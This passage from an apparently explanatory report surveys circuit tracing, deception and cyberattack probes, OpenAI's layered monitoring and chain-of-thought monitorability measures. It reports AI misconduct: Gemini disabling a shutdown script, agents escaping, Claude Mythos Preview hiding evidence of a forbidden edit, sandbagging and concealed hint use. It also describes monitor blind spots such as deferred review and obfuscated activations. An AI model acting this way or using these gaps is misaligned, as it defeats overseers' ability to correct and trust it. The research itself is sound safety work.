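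*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed attribution graphs to recover such chains of causes. The method first trains a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes an activation. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

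The researchers then choose a single prompt and substitute the features for the model's MLPs. They add error nodes to make up the difference between the predicted and the real outputs, and they copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. After these steps, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one

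If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Software removes those with little influence on the answer, and a person then groups similar features and labels the groups.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote Austin. The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. In the real model, the researchers then suppressed the Texas features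 and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, although it appeared nowhere in the model's text.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

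Part of the problem is the transcoder's reconstruction error. In an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%. In Haiku, one with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, even though more features were active on each token (235, compared with 88 in the research model). The two transcoders had different training data, so model size may not account for the whole gap, but the result is consistent with the GPT-4 experiments. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model using only the features, without error nodes, its predicted next token matched the original model's in half of their test cases. They excluded the most predictable tokens, which would have been easier to match.

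Error nodes can make up most of a graph when the input is unusual. In one test, a user asked Haiku in scrambled spelling to write a macro that searches for passwords, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. An inspector would particularly want to explain how a model responds to inputs like this one.

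Holding attention fixed hides another part of the computation. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the option labelled B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

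A replacement model can also produce the right output by a different route from the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, and larger dictionaries seemed to make the match slightly worse. So a larger dictionary may describe the activations better without improving the description of the mechanism, and may even make it worse.

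The amount of computing needed looks more manageable. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times the size. But training the larger model itself also took about 18 times as much computing, because Google trained it on 8 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 2 trillion. By the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, either transcoder would need between 1% and 2% of the computing used to train its model. However, these transcoders are of a size that is practical to train, and there is no reason to think that they capture all of a model's features.

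Collecting the activations also takes compute. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) separates the number of distinct activations from how often training reuses them, and looks for the point where new ones stop helping. Training on fewer new activations would reduce the compute needed for each dictionary, but not the number of features a large model needs.

### Hours per explanation

Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand one of these circuits, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Current models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

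Simplifying the graph saves time but loses information. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how far features, rather than error nodes, account for the most important inputs.

Larger dictionaries also tend to split concepts into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. Because of this splitting, the method includes a step for grouping features by hand.

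Language models can now do much of that grouping. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and had it sort the features into groups. On automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those people made. It recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas question. Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. *ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process, from finding the influential features to describing their roles and checking the descriptions.

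This is a real change from spending a few hours on each prompt. However, the 97% figure comes from a task whose intermediate step the researchers knew beforehand, while an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no known answer to check against. Better labels also cannot recover a computation hidden in error nodes or fixed attention patterns.

More people can try the method than in early 2025. Anthropic released software that builds the graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

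### Circuits in models of different sizes

Older studies suggested that a model's size causes fewer problems for the tools that find its components than for explanations of what those components do. Hendrycks and Hiscott give an example of a fragile explanation from DeepMind's Chinchilla. Standard techniques traced the model's choice of letter in multiple-choice questions to a small set of components, but the researchers' account of what those components represented only partly held when they replaced the letters A to D with random ones.

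Ameisen and colleagues cite a more encouraging result by Tigges and colleagues, who found that many circuits in language models remain consistent across training and model size. If so, an inspector could study a circuit in a small model and then look for it in a larger one. But researchers have mostly described circuits for simple tasks, and these may be a poor guide to behaviour that only large models have.

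Models also don't become easier to interpret just by growing. In 2023 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine image-recognition models by showing people images that strongly activated a unit and asking them to pick another image that would do the same. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret, and no modern model did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The study looked at single units in vision models, and a sparse autoencoder might have found clearer features. Its results suggest that making models easier to interpret will require better tools.

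### Do the features help with safety tasks?

Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. After spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team directly tested whether features were useful for safety.

The team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to be more robust to unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe on the raw activations, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction was largely false. The features also did poorly at unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). Sparse autoencoders were no better than simple directions at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of being tested.

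Templeton and colleagues had found otherwise on Claude 3 Sonnet. With only a handful of examples, directions computed by simple subtraction were hard to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model, even where dictionary features succeeded. The two findings are compatible because a dictionary is most useful when the inspector has few examples or doesn't know what to look for. Once someone can write a good set of labelled examples, the simpler method tends to match or beat it. The DeepMind team reached much the same view, calling sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery while cutting back its own research on them.

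Circuit tracing has less of a track record on safety tasks. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses it to build a compact graph for individual sentences of a model's written reasoning, aiming to detect reasoning that does not match the internal computation. This is close to what an audit for obfuscation needs, but such a detector can miss computation that the graphs leave out, and a mismatch could come from the replacement model instead of the model under inspection.

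### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. It saw partial successes in the field but judged that near-complete understanding of a network was still "far out of reach". It now prefers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

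The team argues mainly from its own history with dictionaries. It spent months lowering reconstruction error without knowing what level would be good enough, or what a lower error would let anybody do. It learned more from tests on practical tasks. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations.

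Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his expectations by July 2025. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, describes the hope as identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Nobody can yet check whether a method meets that standard, because nobody knows how many concepts a large model has. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk on the change of direction, again cites the Sonnet 4.5 case, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

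Critics reply that this approach selects for quick results. One commenter on the DeepMind essay argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding a practical path within ten years would have discouraged it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that competing black-box methods don't, so the work that survives is whatever improves the metric, whether or not it adds understanding. Ameisen and colleagues still describe the ultimate aim of circuit research as a map whose parts are interpretable and valid across all inputs, and they admit that their own graphs fall short because each is valid for only one prompt.

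The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. The DeepMind team does not want ambitious work to stop, cannot rule out that it will succeed, and disagrees internally about how much of it the field needs. In its essay, the team also acknowledges a weakness in its own approach, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A practical task can test only for problems that someone thought to include. This limit is the best reason to keep funding broad methods even while they lose most direct comparisons.

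For a safety requirement, though, the pragmatists have the stronger case. A developer who uses a tool to support a claim needs to know how often the tool works today, and can measure that by testing it on a task but not from a reconstruction score.

### Has any measure kept pace?

The share of a model's computation that these methods explain has probably not kept pace with its size. Larger models need larger dictionaries to achieve the same error, and the usual score can hide a third of the relevant variance. The best-documented results for production models are for GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are much older than today's leading systems. The 2026 corrections come from models with a few billion weights or fewer, so the size of the gap in a current flagship model remains uncertain.

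As models grow, the compute needed to map their features has stayed manageable only for partial maps. A useful dictionary of features can take a percent or two of the compute used to train the model, at least for the Gemma models, and a developer that can train a frontier model can afford that. The complete catalogue that Templeton and colleagues considered would take more compute than training the model itself.

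These methods have improved most in how much human time they need. Software can now annotate thousands of graphs, so people can focus on the few that look suspicious. It is still unknown how many suspicious graphs the software misses.

Dictionaries and circuits are useful as search tools, but once the inspector knows what to look for, methods that need fewer resources are usually the first choice. A developer can cite a feature or circuit as evidence about a model if it holds up when tested by intervention. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the model is safe, and that evidence gets weaker as the model grows relative to the dictionary.

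## Do probes and activation readers work on the largest models?

A probe is the obvious tool when an inspector already knows what to look for. Google and OpenAI both now use probes to monitor their leading models, even though Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique". Running a linear probe is easy even on a very large model, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only the product w·h. In a model with 12 billion weights and activations of about 4,000 numbers, that adds roughly 8,000 operations per token to the model's own 24 billion.

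The doubts about probes and activation readers concern their accuracy. A probe has to catch enough bad cases without raising more false alarms than staff can handle, including on inputs unlike its training examples. Activation readers, which describe activations in words, can answer questions that no probe was trained for, but their errors are harder to detect.

### Probes for deception

The best-known experiment comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic situations, where the model concealed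 insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

The 1% figure is for chat unrelated to deception. Honest answers about insider trading would be a harder test, because a probe that detects shady topics rather than deception would flag them too.

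Later benchmarks have used more varied lies. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, and varies the reason for the lie and what it was about. The detectors tested, including white-box ones, systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone, which are the cases where an inspector would most want the activations.

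*AgentDecept* (2026) tests tool-using AI agents under pressure to deceive, with probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A combined detector for all three kinds of deception caught 35.9% at the 2% setting, despite an AUROC of 0.943.

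An extreme example shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose every deceptive run scored higher than exactly 97% of the harmless ones. The AUROC would be 0.97, which looks excellent. But a threshold that only 2% of harmless runs exceed would be higher than every deceptive run's score, so the probe would catch none of them. A developer who reports only an AUROC has therefore said little about how well the probe would work in use.

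The false positive rate in *AgentDecept* is also per turn, and an agent may take many turns. If errors were independent, a detector with a 2% rate per turn would flag about a third of harmless 20-turn runs at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

In *AgentDecept*, Gemini produced the runs, but the probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probes therefore could not have detected anything that Gemini represented internally but that left no trace in the transcripts. Reading a second model's activations is a practical way to monitor a closed model, but it gives up the main advantage of a white-box method.

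These experiments used different models, lies and harmless examples, so we can't conclude from the figures that deception probes got worse between 2025 and 2026. The figures do show that 95% recall in one setting is no reason to expect it in another.

### Gemini's probes for cyberattacks

The most detailed account of probes in a commercial product is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes to recognise when a user was asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Experts can label such requests by reading them, which makes this easier than detecting deception in one respect, but they are hard to distinguish from the ordinary work of programmers and security staff.

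Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts and single- or multi-turn conversations, then tested them on much longer inputs, including harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The simplest probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

The cause lies in how a probe turns many tokens into one score. The simplest design takes the average:

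score = average of w·h over all tokens

Suppose a probe flags any prompt whose average token score is above 0. A harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is (1,000 − 100) / 200 = 4.5, so the probe flags it. If the user pastes the same request into 99,900 tokens of harmless code, its tokens still score 10, but the average falls to about −0.99 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

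Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem and creates the opposite one:

score = highest w·h of any token

The request now scores 10 no matter how much code surrounds it. But any harmless token can also score high by chance. If one in a million does, a 200-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and a MultiMax probe adds up the highest scores from several learned scoring rules. The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest, which makes one stray token less likely to raise an alarm. For comparison, they also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read and classify each prompt.

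| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe (20 rules) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
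| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro created the disguised attacks by rewriting each request as part of a story, and another check confirmed that the model's response was still harmful. The rolling-window probe's better way of combining tokens fixed the problem of length, but the probe still missed more than two-fifths of the disguised attacks. The miss rates also depend on each probe's threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

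An attention probe trained on both short and long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. The activations therefore contained the information, and the earlier failure came from the probe. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for designs that could learn from short ones. A drop in a probe's recall can thus occur because the model has stopped representing the property in a readable form, or because the inputs have changed in a way the probe handles badly.

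### Why probes work best as a first screen

On ordinary short prompts, the rolling-window probe had a false positive rate of 0.7%. If 100 of every million prompts were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Only one alarm in 78 would be real, which is too few to justify blocking users based on an alarm alone.

Kramár and colleagues instead combine the probe with a language model in a cascade. A low probe score clears the prompt, a very high one flags it, and anything in between goes to the language model:

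- score ≤ τ₁: pass
- τ₁ < score < τ₂: ask the language model
- score ≥ τ₂: flag

When the probe passed about 8% of cases on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower error than either alone on a measure that weights false alarms heavily. A cascade of the two that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone. The error bars are wide, so the ranking is uncertain, but the saving is clear. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

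Attackers can still evade these defences by adapting to them. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, produced activations that probes misread while the harmful behaviour persisted, although this evasion reduced the model's performance on a complex task.

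### Does accuracy change with model size?

These experiments can't show whether probes become more or less accurate as models grow. Apollo tested its probes on a 70-billion-parameter model, Google on a production model and *AgentDecept* on a smaller open one, but the tasks, training examples and thresholds also differed. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to fit the same kind of probe to the same examples in several models of one family, then compare recall at a fixed false positive rate.

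Linear probes could plausibly work better or worse on larger models. A larger model may represent a concept such as deception more distinctly, which would make it easier for a probe to detect. But a larger model is also more likely to recognise that an example used to train the probe is artificial. If most of the "deceptive" examples are obviously staged and the honest ones aren't, the probe may learn to detect staging instead of deception.

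In the Gemini experiments, more capable text-reading monitors were not always more accurate. The weighted error fell from 3.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 2.0% with the more capable Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, did no better at 2.2%. Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash on harmless security questions but missed more attacks. These differences matter for probes because a probe is worth running only if it adds something to the best text monitor the developer can afford.

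### OpenAI's probes and where it skips them

OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers, the first of which is activation probes. OpenAI expanded the system after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation, and every environment where the model uses tools, for models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

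The probes look for worrying patterns in an agent's activations, and OpenAI has tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that produces false alarms. Anything they flag goes to a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. If this review finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. For sensitive work, another automated layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

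In this arrangement, a probe selects which traffic gets a closer look, and the reviewer determines what happened. A false alarm uses only some of the reviewer's computing time, but a miss is more serious because traffic that the probes pass would normally get no further review.

OpenAI guards against such misses by sending the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still testing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The sample works well for finding common blind spots and estimating how much the probes miss. If they pass 40 bad runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. On average it will include two, and if the reviewer recognises both, multiplying by 20 recovers the total of 40. But if the probes pass a single disastrous run, the sample has only a 5% chance of including it.

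OpenAI does not use the probes on frontier reinforcement learning, in which it trains its most advanced models by rewarding them for completing tasks, or on its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. That traffic goes straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which could mean that they would raise too many alarms there or miss too much. During training, unlike in ordinary use, the model's weights also keep changing, so its internal representations could drift and cause a probe fitted to an earlier version to misread the current one.

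OpenAI uses a more expensive reviewer, rather than relying on probes, to clear all the activity in which a missed problem could do the most damage. The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

The choice also makes models harder to inspect. If a model in training stopped writing its reasoning openly, there would be no probe in front of the reviewer to detect a mismatch.

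OpenAI's successes so far provide little evidence about probes in particular. In its replay of the July attack, the system as a whole alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In September the monitors flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That escape happened in a training run, so if OpenAI was already having such runs bypass the probes, the reviewer detected it rather than the probes.

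OpenAI doesn't report what share of misbehaviour its monitors detect. It says reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. False alarms still limit how OpenAI can use the results. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. Other alerts go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched these off for internal Codex traffic.

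Even a probe with perfect recall can't flag traffic that never reaches it. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the version of OpenAI's monitor used until 21 July, before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could put off review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

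### How an activation reader learns

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained activation readers to answer many kinds of questions about another model's activations, then tested them on tasks far from the training data.

Researchers train activation readers on questions with known answers, most of which come from text. They run a passage through the model under study, record its activations at some of the tokens, and insert them into the reader's input. The standard recipe combines conversations about activations, two-answer classification tasks, and a task in which the reader sees the activations from part of a passage and predicts the words before or after it. This last task needs no human labels, because the passage supplies the answer.

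Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained readers could handle unfamiliar tasks, and that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved performance. In one demonstration, they trained a model to play Taboo, in which it must get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. The reader identified the aim of the game and the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations alone.

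This flexibility makes readers attractive to an inspector who does not know what a model might be hiding. Readers take more compute than probes, though, because a language model has to write each answer. An inspector can apply a probe to every token of a long run but would have to choose which parts to examine with a reader.

### Plausible accounts that may be false

An activation reader produces a fluent answer whatever the activation contains, so you can't tell from the wording whether the answer is a reading or a guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one source of error. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so a reader can reconstruct that text and answer the question from it alone.

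Suppose an inspector asks an activation reader whether a lending model has inferred an applicant's race, and the application mentions Howard University. The reader might recover the university's name from the lending model's activations, infer that the applicant is probably Black, and answer yes. The answer would sound like a finding about the lending model, even though the reader made the inference and the lending model might never have made it.

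The same doubt can apply to the Taboo game. If the activations come from a point after the model has given some hints, a reader could recover those hints from the activations and guess "tree" from them, as any other player would. A sensible control is to give a similar language model the transcript without the activations. If that model answers 70% of the questions correctly and the reader answers 80%, the activations account for at most the extra 10 points.

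*Building Better Activation Oracles* also criticizes the standard training data, both the conversations and the word-prediction task. It proposes using better conversations, activations from several layers and token positions at once, training text written by the model under study, and a stronger signal when inserting the activations. These changes only partly solve the problems. According to the paper, the biggest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels, which nobody has found yet.

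### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes, have a check built into their training. One module, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. A second module, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

h → description → ĥ

Training rewards both modules when ĥ is close to h. The reconstructor could not recover h well from a vague or irrelevant description, so the verbaliser has to produce text that contains information about h. This works like a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of a list of features.

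A close reconstruction shows that the description as a whole carries information about the activation, but parts of the description may still be false. For example, the verbaliser might describe the activation (3, 1, 2) as "an applicant from group G with a steady income, writing in a hurry", and the reconstructor might return (3, 1, 1.9) from that description. If an inspector deletes "writing in a hurry" and the reconstructor still returns (3, 1, 1.9), those words contributed nothing to the reconstruction, and the verbaliser may have made them up. The inspector could test each claim in the description this way.

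The words may also not mean what they seem to, because training only tests whether the reconstructor can use them. The two modules could come to use a phrase that reliably stands for some pattern in the activations but would mislead a person who took it literally. The Decoder notes that the explanations read like plausible accounts of a model's thinking even though the training objective is purely technical. That is encouraging, but false explanations are also harder to spot when they are plausible.

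Anthropic has nevertheless used these tools on its largest models. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model refused and said nothing about being tested, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion of being tested more than 5% of the time, and in most of those ten the model almost never voiced it. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how often the descriptions indicate the same suspicion during ordinary work for real users.

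An activation reader's description is more credible when another method agrees with it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file that was off limits, removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. The activation reader described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". That could have been guessed from the transcript alone, which the reader may have reconstructed from the activations. But researchers also found that representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were active at that point. Both methods used the same activations, so they could share an error. To find out whether concealment influenced the model's decision, researchers would have to suppress its representation and see whether the model still removed the evidence.

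## How can a loss of inspectability be measured?

A developer who relies on inspection has to check whether each new version of a model is as inspectable as the last. The most developed measurements are of written reasoning, and OpenAI now reports them for its reasoning models. No equivalent set of measurements is in common use for activations, but several researchers have tested whether a probe built for one version of a model works on the next.

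### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated on a task. The monitor is usually another language model, which reads the agent's chain of thought, its actions or both. OpenAI's score, g-mean², combines two rates:

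g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches. The true negative rate is the share of harmless runs that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Accuracy alone would be misleading because bad runs are usually rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are bad. The monitor above classifies 45 bad runs and 760 harmless ones correctly, so its accuracy is 80.5%. A monitor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 95%, but its g-mean² is 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging runs at random scores 0.25 at best, so a score of 0.3 is poor.

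The product can also be the same for monitors that make different errors. Reversing the two rates, for example, still gives a score of 0.72. If 10 of 10,000 runs are bad, the first monitor catches nine and raises about 2,000 false alarms, while the one with reversed rates catches eight and raises about 1,000. A developer should therefore report both rates next to the score.

### Three families of test

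Calculating these rates requires knowing the right answer for each run. OpenAI's suite, which has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, establishes the right answers in three ways.

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the agent's situation and check whether its behaviour changes. The monitor then has to find evidence of the cause in the chain of thought. Process tests use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests use a property of the output that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the agent's reasoning or actions.

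Intervention tests are the most relevant to decision factors because researchers know what caused the behaviour. In an outcome-property test, a monitor could do fairly well just by recognising tasks on which models tend to cheat.

The suite covers ordinary problem-solving as well as bias, flattery and several kinds of misconduct. OpenAI found its models generally very monitorable, but much less so on a test called Scruples, which concerns reasoning about whether to please the user. A developer who published only an average would hide that weakness. The ordinary tasks also give evaluators cases to score when a model rarely misbehaves, although OpenAI does not know how well these tasks predict real failures.

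### Anthropic's hint experiments

In a simple intervention test in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that gave the answer and told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system. The researchers confirmed that the models were using the hints, then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them.

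Overall, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For unauthorised-access hints, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%. The Decoder reports 20% for Claude and 29% for R1 on potentially harmful prompts as a group. Which model appears more open therefore depends on the hint, and a different set of hints could reverse the ranking.

These percentages resemble a true positive rate, but with no equivalent of a true negative rate. A model that mentioned the hint in every answer, even when it hadn't used the hint, would get 100%.

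Anthropic also repeated the test during training. When it rewarded an earlier snapshot of Claude for correct answers to hard maths and coding problems, the model at first mentioned hints more often, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rates then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and further training did not raise them. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Some wrote long justifications for the wrong answer.

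The experiment's main weakness is that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A model can follow a hint in a single step, but it might have to write down parts of a longer plan. The test also works only if the model follows hints. If a later version ignores them, there are no cases to score, and the test can't show whether the model's reasoning has become more or less open.

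### When the intervention does nothing

That problem caused a false alarm at OpenAI. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the suite's datasets, along with a correction for noisy cases (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

OpenAI samples 30 answers to each problem with the intervention and 30 without it, and estimates

effect = rate of the behaviour with the intervention − rate without it

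The original method kept every problem where the hint's estimated effect was above zero. But if a hint does nothing, about half of the estimates will still be above zero by chance. The monitor then gets a lower score for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

Guan and colleagues now split the answers at random, using 60% to decide whether a problem qualifies and the rest to calculate the score. To qualify, a problem's effect must exceed 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 4 of 18 samples with the hint and 3 of 18 without it. The effect is about 0.06 and the standard error about 0.13, so the problem does not qualify because its effect would have to exceed 0.26. Using separate answers for the score matters because the chance variation that helped a problem qualify would otherwise also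 affect its score.

The false alarm concerned sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. During one of OpenAI's large training runs, the score for detecting sandbagging appeared to fall, as if the model had begun to hide it. When the researchers read the samples, they found that many of the wrong answers late in the run were ordinary mistakes. After they corrected for this, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, which is too few for OpenAI to report a score. Omitting the score is less misleading than reporting the old one, but it doesn't show that the model was still monitorable.

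### Comparing like with like

A monitorability score depends on both the agent and its monitor, so a better monitor can hide a decline in the agent's monitorability. Suppose last year's model scored 0.72 with last year's monitor, and the new model scores 0.74 with a new monitor. If the old model scores 0.80 with the new monitor, the new model is harder to monitor, scoring 0.06 lower under the same monitor, even though the reported score rose. The developer can find this out only by running the same monitor on both models.

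OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable, so a new version could score lower simply because its default setting makes it write less reasoning. When OpenAI compared models of different sizes, it ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort and compared runs with similar capability.

Follow-up questions can also affect the result. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them whether they had used a hint or done "something sketchy". This improved monitorability, but less so when the monitor saw only the reply to the follow-up and not the new chain of thought. If a developer introduced such questions between testing two versions of a model, the difference in measured monitorability would partly reflect the questions.

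Guan and colleagues measure whether a monitor can predict what matters, so a chain of thought can score well without recording everything the model computed. In their example, a model does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

### Controlling the chain of thought

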